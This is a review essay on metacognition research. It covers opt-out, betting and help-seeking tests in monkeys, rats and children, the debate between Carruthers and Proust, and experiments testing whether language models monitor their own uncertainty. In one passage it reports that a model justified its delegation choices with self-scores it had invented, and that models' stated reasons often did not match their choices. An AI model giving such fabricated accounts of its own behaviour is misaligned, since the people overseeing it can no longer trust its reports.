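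The 2016 argument shows that a model's good fit isn't evidence that an animal lacks metacognition, but it doesn't make the curves evidence for metacognition again. Choices can't decide between two explanations that both predict them, which was Crystal and Foote's main point. Settling the dispute requires results that the explanations predict differently, such as the effect of a memory load.

### When a fixed bias is good enough

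Morgan's canon is a rule for researchers, and it doesn't show which mechanism evolution would favour. An animal might do well enough by always or never declining the test, which requires no flexible mechanism. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, simulated the conditions under which the benefits of monitoring would outweigh its drawbacks.

Each simulated animal makes 100 choices. Opting out pays 1 point. Attempting the task pays R points if the animal succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the chance of success varies from one choice to the next. The animal inherits two traits:

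- *Metacognition*, M, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how accurately the animal estimates its chance of success. The estimate varies around the true chance with a standard deviation of 1 − M.
- *Bias*, B, runs from −1 to 1. The animal adds it to every estimate, so a negative bias makes it more inclined to opt out whatever the task.

The animal attempts the task if its adjusted estimate times R is greater than 1. At the end of its life it loses c × M points for its metacognition, with c between 5 and 20. Animals with more points leave more offspring, which inherit their traits with small random changes.

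When the chance of success hardly varied, little metacognition evolved, along with a strong bias towards attempting easy tasks and declining moderate or hard ones. For example, if a task has an average success rate of 25% and a reward of 2 points, attempting it earns half a point on average, while declining it earns one point. With the smallest variation Watson used, even perfect monitoring would add only about a tenth of a point over the 100 choices, far less than the penalty for monitoring.

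Monitoring is most worthwhile when the chance of success varies widely. If that chance averages 50% and the reward is 2 points, always attempting and always declining both earn about 100 points. Perfect monitoring would add about 32 points at the greatest variation, more than the largest penalty for monitoring. At the smallest variation it would add about 9, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is small.

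Metacognition evolved most strongly when the task was hard but the reward was high (3 or 4 points). An animal that always declined would miss the occasional easy success, while one that always tried would usually fail. As a speculative example, Watson describes an omnivore that can eat plants or hunt more valuable prey, which usually gets away.

When the task was easy and the rewards were high, it hardly mattered whether an animal relied on metacognition or bias. Watson fixed metacognition at several levels and let bias evolve, and average rewards were roughly the same at every level. The bias that evolved was towards attempting the task. Watson suggests that capuchins, which rarely opt out, may have evolved under similar conditions. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence that capuchins tolerate risk.

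A fixed bias is easier to detect than a response-strength mechanism. An animal that relied on bias alone would decline easy and hard trials about equally often, which Hampton's criteria would detect. The model can't settle the dispute over associative explanations, because Watson assumes that opt-out tests can measure metacognition. Watson notes that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success. In the model, an animal reads a noisy signal, which could be about the world or about the animal itself.

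### Where researchers agree

Most researchers now accept that simple associative learning is not the whole explanation, at least for some primates. *The highs and lows of theoretical interpretation in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Couchman and Beran, 2012) described an emerging consensus that animals share functional parallels with human metacognition. Twelve years later, Subias and colleagues described a firmer consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, and that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain their behavior in these tests. They consider the evidence on capuchins unclear.

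Subias and colleagues also hold that every available method leaves some other explanation open, so the consensus rests on the combined results of many experiments. Combining methods helps, but an animal might use a different strategy in each. They therefore suggest making animals switch between tasks within a session to see whether one strategy carries over. They also suggest building models that predict performance across several tasks. A model that had to predict how the same monkey declines trials, bets and seeks information would be much harder to fit after the fact than a model of one curve.

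They add that people may also rely on external cues when they judge what they know. If so, a monkey's use of a cue would not by itself show that it lacked metacognition, but it would show that the test had not revealed any private access.

Researchers disagree about whether an animal is monitoring its uncertainty or merely acting on it when it declines to answer because it leans only weakly toward each possible answer.

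## Brain evidence and the dispute over what confidence shows

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued since 2008 that an animal can decline a hard trial because its belief about the world is weak, without representing that it has a belief. This objection holds even if every associative account fails. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that monkeys and apes make flexible decisions that go beyond learned associations, but deny that the tests show these animals thinking about their own minds.

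### The argument from risk

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Metacognition is cognition *about* one's own cognition. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought, because it concerns the line. "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is second-order, because it concerns the thinker's own state.
2. A process can control or monitor another without representing it. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody calls attention metacognition.
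3. An animal can pass the opt-out tests by assessing risk. It anticipates the outcome of each response, reacts to it with a good or bad feeling, and picks the response that feels best. When a discrimination is hard, both answers seem likely to end in a timeout, so opting out feels better.
4. People make many decisions this way, and psychologists don't think that assessing a risk requires metacognition.

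Carruthers and Williams conclude that the results give us no reason to think that monkeys represent their own uncertainty, although monkeys might do so.

Carruthers and Williams require something in the animal to represent its doubt but, like Kammerer and Frankish, they don't require the animal to represent that doubt as a mental state.

They apply the same reasoning to Hampton's memory tests. Like Crystal and Foote, they think a monkey can pass by having a memory, without monitoring it. In their view, having a memory involves acting differently than one would without it.

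This is persuasive when the monkey uses its memory to pick out a picture, but less so for Hampton's monkeys, which decided whether to take the test before the pictures appeared and so had to use the memory to predict how well they would do. That could be described as a prediction about the monkey itself, though Carruthers and Williams would call it a prediction about food.

Carruthers and Williams also give little weight to people's reports that they opt out because they feel unsure, since people are practised at explaining behaviour, including their own, but often get the causes wrong. They would accept that uncertainty made these people opt out, but not that being aware of it did.

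In 2019, Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and two colleagues tested this view on adults with and without autism. The participants took an opt-out test modelled on the one used with monkeys and rated their confidence in words. If both tasks draw on metacognition, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the opt-out test but worse on the verbal ratings. The ability to work out what other people are thinking helped predict the verbal ratings but not the opt-outs.

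Carruthers takes this as support for his theory that people know their own minds by applying to themselves the abilities they use to understand others. The missing correlation counts against the idea that one feeling of doubt drives both opt-outs and verbal reports. However, how well people opt out also depends on their attitude to risk, which could hide a modest correlation. Carruthers and Williams also admit that there might be two separate kinds of metacognition, only one of which relies on understanding other minds.

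### Monitoring by feeling

In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) defends a distinction between *conceptual* metacognition, which uses beliefs about the self and the mind, and *procedural* metacognition, which works through feelings and needs no concepts of mental states.

Proust's account of these feelings draws on the psychologist Asher Koriat. The brain picks up cues about how an attempt to remember something is going, such as how quickly an answer comes and how many alternatives come with it. The person doesn't notice these cues, but they produce a feeling of confidence or doubt that the person acts on. The brain learns from experience which cues tend to precede success. An animal could learn this too, without knowing what a memory is.

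On this account, the animal estimates its own accuracy separately from the reward at stake. The monkeys that cashed in their tokens more readily when they had more to lose could have been just as sure of their answers as before, but needed more confidence to risk the tokens.

Experiments on children suggest that a signal of accuracy can guide behaviour before a child can report it. Paulus, Proust and Sodian (2013) taught children aged about three and a half which object went with which animal. The children then chose an object for each animal and rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

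Proust thinks a study of infants separates monitoring from mere strength of memory. Goupil and Kouider (2016) hid a toy in one of two boxes and let infants of 12 and 18 months point to the box they wanted. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long an infant kept searching. The infants' persistence depended on both the delay and whether they had pointed correctly. According to Proust, if memory strength alone drove the search, persistence would vary only with the delay. That doesn't follow, because memories can differ in strength after the same delay. An infant with a stronger memory would be more likely both to point to the right box and to keep searching there.

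Carruthers objects that counting procedural monitoring as metacognition makes the idea trivial, since the systems that control movement also monitor themselves and correct their errors. Proust replies that metacognition belongs to the whole agent rather than to a subsystem, controls activities such as remembering and learning, and works through conscious feelings that the agent can use or ignore. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test on animals, because researchers can't check whether a monkey feels anything when it opts out.

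Some of this dispute is about words, as Proust herself says. The philosopher Gary Comstock thinks metacognition is always conscious and would prefer to call the unconscious kind just cognition. In *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (2019), he worries that researchers are stretching the term too far. But the dispute is also about mechanism, namely whether an animal has any estimate of its own performance beyond the evidence it uses to answer.

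Comparative psychologists can reply that they never claimed that monkeys think about their thoughts. In 2009, Smith and colleagues asked researchers to work towards a theory of the "cognitive and decisional" capacities behind opting out, and Smith, Couchman and Beran later wrote of functional parallels with human metacognition. The reply is reasonable, but psychologists who make it concede a lot to Carruthers and Williams, who also think that people and monkeys do the same thing in these tests. Carruthers and Williams think that neither needs metacognition to do it, so a functional parallel can't show that this view is wrong.

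### How one value gives an answer and a confidence level

Signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on noisy evidence, shows how little an animal needs in order to opt out well. Suppose a monkey judges whether dots on a screen are moving left or right, and both directions are equally likely. Its brain reduces what it sees to a single number, x. When the dots move right, x varies around +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and when they move left, it varies around −1 by the same amount. The monkey answers "right" if x is positive and "left" if it is negative. The probability that it is correct is:

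p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|))

The sign of x gives the answer, and its distance from zero, |x|, gives the confidence. If x is 0.2, the monkey answers "right" and has a 60% chance of being correct. If x is 1.5, the monkey also answers "right" but has a 95% chance of being correct.

If the monkey can instead take a sure reward worth 80% of the reward for a correct answer, it should do so whenever p is below 80%, that is, when x lies between −0.69 and 0.69. It then opts out on about 33% of trials and gets 93% of the others right, compared with 84% when it has to answer every time. The monkey has used only x, which concerns the dots. Carruthers would say it is acting on the strength of its evidence, and someone with a looser definition could say it is monitoring its accuracy.

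With a separate second-order estimate, the monkey could judge how far to trust x. Suppose the monkey is tired and the standard deviation of x has doubled to 2. A value of 1.5 now gives only a 68% chance of being correct. A monkey that ignored its tiredness would still put the chance at 95% and answer, while one that also estimated its own reliability would take the sure reward. The second monkey's confidence would have changed while x and its preferred answer stayed the same.

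The separate estimate could also fail on its own, leaving a monkey as accurate as before but worse at knowing when to opt out. Researchers can look for this pattern in brain studies.

### Rats that wait for a reward

*Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which rats smelled a mixture of odours and reported which one was dominant. The researchers varied the mixture to make the choice easier or harder. According to Proust, the reward for a correct choice came only after several seconds, and while waiting, the rat could give up and start again by returning to the port where it had smelled the mixture. Rats tended to give up on trials where they had reason to be uncertain.

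The researchers also recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. The activity of about 20% of these neurons predicted whether the rat's choice would turn out to be correct.

Given the same mixture, the rats chose correctly on some trials and incorrectly on others, and their willingness to wait differed between correct and incorrect trials. A learned value for each mixture can't explain this difference, because the mixture was the same. Proust concludes that the results are incompatible with first-order learning about the reward value of a stimulus.

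She is right about that kind of learning, but a first-order process that varies from trial to trial could still explain the results. In the dots example, x is on average 1.29 away from zero when the monkey correctly answers "right", but only 0.53 away when it wrongly answers "left" to the same motion. A rat that waited longer when its evidence was stronger would therefore give up sooner after errors, even if the mixture never changed.

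Proust also says that the neurons' activity correlated with the accuracy of the choice and not with predicted reward. These are hard to separate in this task because only correct choices earned a reward, so the chance of being correct was also the best estimate of the chance of reward. *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* treats waiting time as directly reflecting how much reward the subject expects, which is close to Carruthers's view of what drives these decisions.

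Waiting may also depend on how quickly the rat responded, which it could notice about its own behaviour. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that rats waited longer after quick responses, whether they were right or wrong. A rat could have learned that its slow choices were rarely rewarded, and so waited less after them.

The recordings show only that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex correlates with confidence. Armin Lak, Kepecs and others later found that rats need this region to adjust their waiting to their confidence, according to the title of their paper as given in Neuroscience News' *Gambling with Confidence*. This is evidence that the region helps cause the behaviour. Both accounts remain possible, though, because the region could do so by estimating either the animal's accuracy or the expected reward.

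### Monkeys offered a sure reward

*Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) describes a task close to the example with the dots. Two rhesus monkeys watched dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. A varying share of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. It got a drink for a correct answer and a short timeout for an error.

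On half the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at it guaranteed about 80% of the full reward. The monkeys didn't know in advance whether this target would appear, so they had to judge the direction on every trial.

The monkeys chose the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than when it wasn't available, at almost every level of difficulty. This was true even when the researchers repeated exactly the same pattern of dots. Their choices must therefore have depended partly on something that varied inside them, which an observer watching the screen could not have used.

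Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps plan eye movements. Each neuron became more active when the monkey was going to choose one direction and less active when it was going to choose the other. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, the activity was already at an intermediate level before the third target appeared.

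The average would also have been intermediate if the monkey had made a firm decision every time, with the neurons highly active on half of those trials and nearly silent on the rest. But the activity varied significantly less from trial to trial than it would have in that case.

The link with the sure reward also remained when the researchers subtracted the average activity for each strength and direction of motion. Random fluctuations in the neurons' activity therefore predicted whether the monkey would choose the sure reward, even among trials of the same difficulty.

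These results fit the first-order account well. The activity resembles x in the example, since its direction predicts the answer and its distance from the middle predicts the confidence. Kiani and Shadlen's model is slightly more complex because it also uses the time taken to reach a decision, but it doesn't need a separate process to evaluate the choice. They said in a University of Washington release that a choice leaves behind "a quantity that represents a degree of belief". This is a belief about the dots, and Carruthers would accept that a monkey acts on it.

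The results don't rule out a second-order process elsewhere in the brain. Such a process would depend on the evidence, so any neuron that carried the evidence would correlate with confidence. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* found that using light to suppress neurons in a region that processes motion shifted both the monkeys' judgments of direction and their confidence. This is expected if both depend on the same evidence, but it doesn't show whether anything else contributes to confidence.

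### Silencing the regions that guide bets

An intervention is more informative if it changes confidence while leaving the answers alone. The possible causes of poor bets make different predictions:

| What the intervention disrupts | Accuracy of answers | Quality of bets |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence or memory itself | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| The weighing of risks in general | Unchanged | Gets worse for every kind of memory |
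| A process that assesses one kind of memory | Unchanged | Gets worse for that kind of memory only |

*Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind on two Japanese macaques. Each monkey saw four pictures, one at a time. After a delay of 3.5 to 5.5 seconds, it saw a test picture next to a symbol meaning "not seen". It had to move a joystick towards the picture if it was one of the four, or towards the symbol if it wasn't. Before finding out whether it was right, the monkey placed a high or low bet. A high bet brought the most juice if the answer was correct, but no juice and a ten-second timeout if it was wrong. A low bet earned a smaller amount of juice either way.

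The monkeys bet high more often when they had answered correctly. They answered more slowly when they were wrong, but within both right and wrong answers, response time didn't differ significantly between high and low bets. This removes much of the concern that monkeys in betting tasks base their bets on how slowly they answered.

The researchers scanned the monkeys' brains and looked for regions that were more active before high bets than before low ones. A region in the upper part of the prefrontal cortex showed this pattern for the first three pictures on the list, and a region further back in the frontal lobe showed it for the last picture. Miyamoto and colleagues call these memories "remote" and "recent", although the monkeys had seen all of the pictures only seconds earlier.

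They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one of the two regions on both sides of the brain. Each region received the drug in nine sessions. The monkeys did about 60 trials before the injection and about 60 afterwards. The researchers measured the quality of the bets with the phi coefficient, which is 1 when bets match accuracy perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. For example, a monkey that bet high on 45 of 60 right answers and 10 of 40 wrong ones would score 0.49.

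Silencing the prefrontal region made the monkeys' bets significantly worse for the first three pictures, but not for the last picture or for new ones. Silencing the other region made their bets worse only for the last picture. The monkeys' ability to recognise the pictures didn't change significantly in either case, and injections of salt water had no significant effect on the bets.

Silencing the prefrontal region left the monkeys' memories intact but took away some of their ability to bet on them, so something beyond the process that produced the answer must help to produce the bet. A correlation between activity and confidence could not have shown this. The region might have been active before high bets only because the memory was strong, in which case silencing it should have harmed recognition too or had no effect.

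The difference between the two regions also makes a general problem with risk or motivation unlikely. A monkey that had stopped caring about timeouts, or had forgotten what the betting symbols meant, would have bet badly on every kind of picture. Carruthers's account could easily explain that kind of loss, but it didn't predict that betting on older pictures and betting on newer ones would be impaired separately.

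The study used only two monkeys, and nine sessions could have missed a small effect on recognition, but other work points the same way. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) found that damage to an upper region of the prefrontal cortex impaired macaques' judgments about their memory, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did not. *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* reports that in people, damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex can make confidence less accurate without affecting task performance.

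Of the three experiments, the one by Miyamoto and colleagues gives Proust's view the most support. Proust expects animals to have a way of assessing their own performance that is separate from the performance itself, and in this experiment the researchers disrupted one without the other. Miyamoto goes further in a University of Tokyo release, describing the finding as a circuit specialised in "metamemory for introspection".

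Carruthers can still reply that the silenced region only relays the strength of a memory to the parts of the brain that weigh risks. Cutting that connection would impair the monkey's bets but not its recognition, even if nothing in the monkey represented the memory as a memory. To answer him, researchers would have to show what the region's signals represent. They could change how reliable a monkey's memory is without changing how strong it seems, then check whether the region's activity follows the reliability or the strength.

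## Language models offered the choice to decline or delegate

When a monkey declines a memory test, researchers can't see what it would have answered, so they have to rely on forced trials. A language model can start each conversation with no memory of the last, so an experimenter can ask it a question, record the answer, and later ask the same question with the option to decline. Ackerman built two games on this idea and presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

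### The Delegate Game

The model first takes a baseline test in which it has to answer every question. In the game that follows, Ackerman tells it that it has a teammate and that the team should get as many questions right as possible. The prompt starts with 50 earlier questions. For each one, it shows the model's baseline answer, without saying whether that answer was right, and whether the teammate was right. The teammate doesn't exist, and Ackerman sets its record. The model then gets new questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate.

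A model should answer whenever its probability of being right is higher than the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate got 20 of the 50 questions right, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being right. The teammate's record sets the threshold for answering, as the sure reward does in an animal experiment.

Ackerman used a teammate because a model that has read a lot of human text can guess which questions people find hard and act unsure about those. In the game, the model has to judge from the teammate's record how hard the questions are for the teammate, and it never has to state its confidence.

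The questions came from two existing tests. GPQA has multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, and SimpleQA has short-answer questions about obscure facts. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, giving four sets of about 450 to 500 questions. The models averaged 48% on the multiple-choice sets and 23% on the short-answer sets, so they had many questions worth declining or delegating.

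### Correctness, entropy and surface cues

The simplest measure of monitoring is the correlation between getting a question right at baseline and choosing to answer it in the game. But a positive correlation could come from public cues, such as the length of the question.

A *partial correlation* estimates how much of the link remains when such cues are held constant. For baseline correctness x, the choice to answer y and a single cue z, it is:

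r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose correctness and answering correlate at 0.30, and how easy a question looks correlates at 0.40 with correctness and 0.60 with answering. The partial correlation between correctness and answering is only 0.08 after controlling for how easy the questions look, so the model was mostly relying on that. If how easy a question looks correlated with answering at 0.20 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.24.

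Ackerman controlled for several cues at once, including the question's subject, the type of answer it asked for, its length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For GPQA, he also controlled for human ratings of difficulty. Where possible, he asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right, and controlled for that estimate. These controls remove much of what an outsider could use, but any cues Ackerman didn't measure remain.

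Correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, because a model can guess right or be confidently wrong. For models that release their token probabilities, Ackerman therefore also used the *entropy* of the baseline answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each answer option. If a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. With probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 1.36 bits, and with 25% for each option it is 2 bits, the maximum. A model that acts on its own uncertainty should pass on high-entropy questions, whether or not its answers are right.

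### What the 17 models did

Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many showed a significant partial correlation between baseline correctness and choosing to answer, but few did so on all four question sets, and no correlation exceeded about 0.3. More recent models generally did better.

For a model that is right half the time and answers half the questions, a correlation of 0.3 means answering 65% of the questions it knows and 35% of those it doesn't. That looks weak, but the probability a model gave its baseline answer was also a poor signal of whether the answer was right. Ackerman measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The result ranged across models from 50%, which is chance, to 75%. If confidence is normally distributed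 with the same spread for right and wrong answers, even a model at 75% that used this signal perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.37.

The correlations with entropy were higher, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. They are the better evidence because they test whether the model used the signal it had, however good that signal was. Models that reasoned at length before answering did worse, probably because they ended up almost certain of every answer, so their entropy varied too little to produce a strong correlation.

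Surface cues often predicted the models' choices at least as well as confidence did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* baseline accuracy, so the models were misusing them. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. A person might well expect such questions to be harder, which suggests that the models were following an idea of difficulty that didn't match their own abilities.

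Bias also made the results harder to interpret. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, and some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Grok 3 leaned towards delegating. As with the jays, such differences may reflect boldness more than self-monitoring ability.

A team gains only if the model delegates the right questions often enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team was the only one that ever did better than both the model alone and the teammate alone, beating the better of the two by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone.

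On the questions they chose to answer, the models also changed nearly 30% of their baseline answers, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to. The baseline confidence was therefore sometimes confidence in a different answer. This would tend to weaken the correlations, so the models may have been monitoring themselves somewhat better than the correlations indicate.

The models' explanations did not reliably account for their choices. When Ackerman allowed longer replies, Claude Opus 4.1 often justified its decision by comparing scores. It reported its teammate's score fairly accurately but made up its own, which it had never seen. The invented score was 11 correct out of the 50 earlier questions in one reply and 32 in another, and it tended to support the choice the model was about to make. Grok 3 delegated to a teammate that had answered only 5 of 50 questions correctly, and its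 stated reason was to test whether the teammate had specific knowledge.

### When only the decision is output

In the standard game, the answer letters and the letter for delegating compete to be the next token. If the model strongly favours answer B, it will output B rather than the delegation letter, and if it favours no answer, it may delegate by default. Hampton avoided this problem, called response competition, by making his monkeys decide whether to take the test before they saw it.

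Ackerman ran a version in which the model outputs only "answer" or "delegate", and sees the question again if it chooses to answer. He tested some of the models that had done well in the main game. They generally still delegated more when their baseline entropy was high, but the effect was smaller. The instructions were awkward and may have confused the models, so it isn't clear how much of the original effect was due to competition.

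This control is weaker than Hampton's because the full question is still in the model's input, so its earlier layers can compute how strongly it favors each option before it outputs anything. The new version removes the competition between output tokens, but it doesn't establish whether the decision depends on the strength of the leading answer, which is a first-order state, or on a separate estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

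### Passing a question or rating one's confidence

Ackerman also tried a game without a teammate, which was closer to the usual animal test. The model gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error, and could pass. If passing earns nothing, the model should pass whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

Overall results were similar, but choices in this game depended more on the model's estimate of how hard people would find the question. They also seemed to depend less on baseline entropy, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Adding the teammate therefore helped somewhat with the problem it was meant to solve.

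Asking the models to rate their confidence worked less well. In most cases, their ratings followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their choices in the Delegate Game did. So a model's choice to delegate usually revealed more about its uncertainty than its own description did. This supports the case for borrowing methods from animal research, although the choices also followed surface cues to a considerable degree.

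### The Second Chance Game

Knowing that one is unsure is different from knowing what one would say. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue may be confident that they know it but unable to produce it. In Ackerman's other game, the model sees a question from the baseline test and is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It has to choose a different answer without seeing the earlier one, so it needs to work out what it probably said and avoid it.

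Models change some answers just because the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this by telling them instead that their response had been lost in transmission and asking them to choose again. If a model changes a share n of its answers after this neutral prompt and a share g in the real game, its score is:

(g − n) / (1 − n)

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.375. A model that always changes its answer in the game scores 1, and one that changes its answers equally often in both conditions scores 0.

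Many of the more recent models scored above 0, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Ackerman considered three other ways a model might increase its score without predicting its own answer:

| Strategy | What one would expect to see | What Ackerman found |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an option at random | On questions the model had got wrong, its new answers are no better than chance | No model that raised its score fits this |
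| Pick an implausible option | The model's second choice at baseline comes up no more often than chance | Most models don't fit this, but several might |
| Add noise to the decision | The probabilities are more evenly spread than at baseline | Grok 3, Qwen 3 and some Gemini models fit this |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini raised their scores on both multiple-choice sets in a way that none of these strategies explains. For the second test, Ackerman's earlier report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, shows that when GPT-4.1 changed an answer, it switched to its second choice from the baseline 57% of the time on GPQA and 71% on the factual questions. Picking at random from the three remaining options would give 33%.

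These tests don't rule out another explanation. A model told that an answer was wrong could assume the wrong answer was the option that would look best to anyone, and choose the next best. It would then do well on all three tests without using any information specific to itself. A useful control would be to tell the model that *another* model's answer was wrong. If it avoided its own old answers more reliably than the other model's, on questions where the two had disagreed, it would have to be using information specific to itself.

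The way the models' answers varied with their uncertainty is also hard to reconcile with successful self-prediction. A model that could predict its original answer would always avoid it, and even one choosing at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time. All the models changed their answers less often than that, and they did so most when their baseline entropy was high. This is what one would expect if the instruction only slightly reduced the probability of the model's top answer. A small reduction is enough to change the answer when two options are nearly tied, but not when one option has 95% of the probability.

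Success at one game didn't predict success at the other. OpenAI's models were best at avoiding their old answers, although their tendency to answer rather than delegate had lowered their performance in the Delegate Game. When Grok 3 delegated a short-answer question, it sometimes also gave the answer it would have chosen, and on SimpleQA this often matched its baseline answer. Yet in the Second Chance Game, it didn't change its answers to the same questions more often. It could evidently produce its own likely answer, but didn't use it to choose a different one.

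Researchers disagree about how much metacognition language models have. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) contrast Ackerman's positive result with several studies which conclude that models are still far from judging their own confidence effectively. They also note that researchers use "metacognition" for quite different things, including a model revising its answer after a prompt to reflect.

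The newest model in Ackerman's study was a non-thinking version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Ackerman's conference poster lists tracking newer models as future work, and no one seems to have published a rerun of either game on them. Performance had been improving with each generation, so the low scores may no longer hold.

### Agents that learn from reward

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, stayed closer to the original animal experiments. Their subjects were vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and deep reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Each subject had to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity, and could decline to choose. Correct choices earned a reward and errors brought a punishment. They measured how often each subject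 declined as the stimuli became more alike, and reported "limited evidence" that the systems monitored their uncertainty.

The conference proceedings contain only a one-paragraph abstract of this study. The abstract doesn't name the systems or give the rewards, the number of trials or any effect sizes, and it doesn't mention forced trials or tests with new stimuli. Readers can't tell whether both kinds of system showed the effect, or how the researchers dealt with the simpler explanations.

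Those explanations are especially hard to rule out for the reinforcement learning agents. Le Pelley's simulated monkeys learned to opt out of hard trials from reward alone, so a reinforcement learning agent can be expected to decline the hardest stimuli after enough training. It would be more informative if an agent declined appropriately the first time it met a new kind of stimulus, before reward could train it to do so.

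### Paying an expert

A model that is unsure can also ask for help, as Call and Carpenter's apes could look into the tubes. The review *From Search to Decision* (2026) separates three requirements for a good decision to look something up: recognising uncertainty, deciding to retrieve information, and estimating whether the information is worth the effort of retrieving it. A model could manage one of these and fail at the others.

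You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested all three. A model could answer a multiple-choice question itself or choose a fifth option, which was to consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point, whoever gave it. Consulting cost a fixed fee f and a waiting cost w, even if the expert was wrong. If the expert is right with probability a, a model with probability p of being right should ask only when:

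p < a − f − w

With an 80% accurate expert, a fee of 0.1 and a waiting cost of 0.2, the model should ask the expert when its own chance of being correct, p, is below 50%. You et al. estimated p separately, from the model's answer probabilities when no expert was available, and adjusted it to match the model's actual accuracy.

The main experiment tested seven fairly small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families on 2,291 questions, using 54 combinations of expert accuracy and penalties. All seven asked the expert more often when their confidence was low. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions where they were least confident, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth where they were most confident.

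The models responded badly to almost everything else:

| Condition | What the payoffs imply | What the seven models did |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 points | Asking falls by 10 to 16 percentage points | Changes ranged from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 14.4 |
| Expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with free help | Asking rises by 42 to 72 points | Changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 5.6 |
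| Waiting cost is 1.5 points | Never ask | Asked on 21% to 94% of trials |

With a waiting penalty of 1.5 points, a correct answer from the expert scores at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scores 0. The model therefore scores higher by answering itself, however unsure it is. The macaques on Awajishima also looked into tubes when they already knew where the food was, but looking took only a little effort.

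The wording of the prompt seems to explain part of this. When You and colleagues deducted no points but told the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, five of the seven models asked the expert more often, one of them by 23 percentage points. Mentioning a wait apparently made the expert more attractive, even though a wait of zero seconds changes nothing. A model that asks more often when asking has a drawback may therefore be reacting to the extra words about the expert.

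The models also had trouble combining the numbers. In a task without any actual questions to answer, they picked the better action on only 59% to 69% of trials when given the accuracies and the cost, but on 83% to 99.7% when given the expected score for each action. Monkeys don't face this problem in the same form, because they learn from experience what each choice leads to.

You and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and read the decision from the first token, which may have made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half. These counts combine old and new models, so they don't show that the newest ones share the problem.

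Reasoning did help in a related experiment. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or refer the case to a person. If an error costs four times as much as a referral, the model should refer any case where its chance of being right is below 1 − ¼, or 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and referring in 65% of cases at first, and in 87% when given both more reasoning and a statement of the costs.

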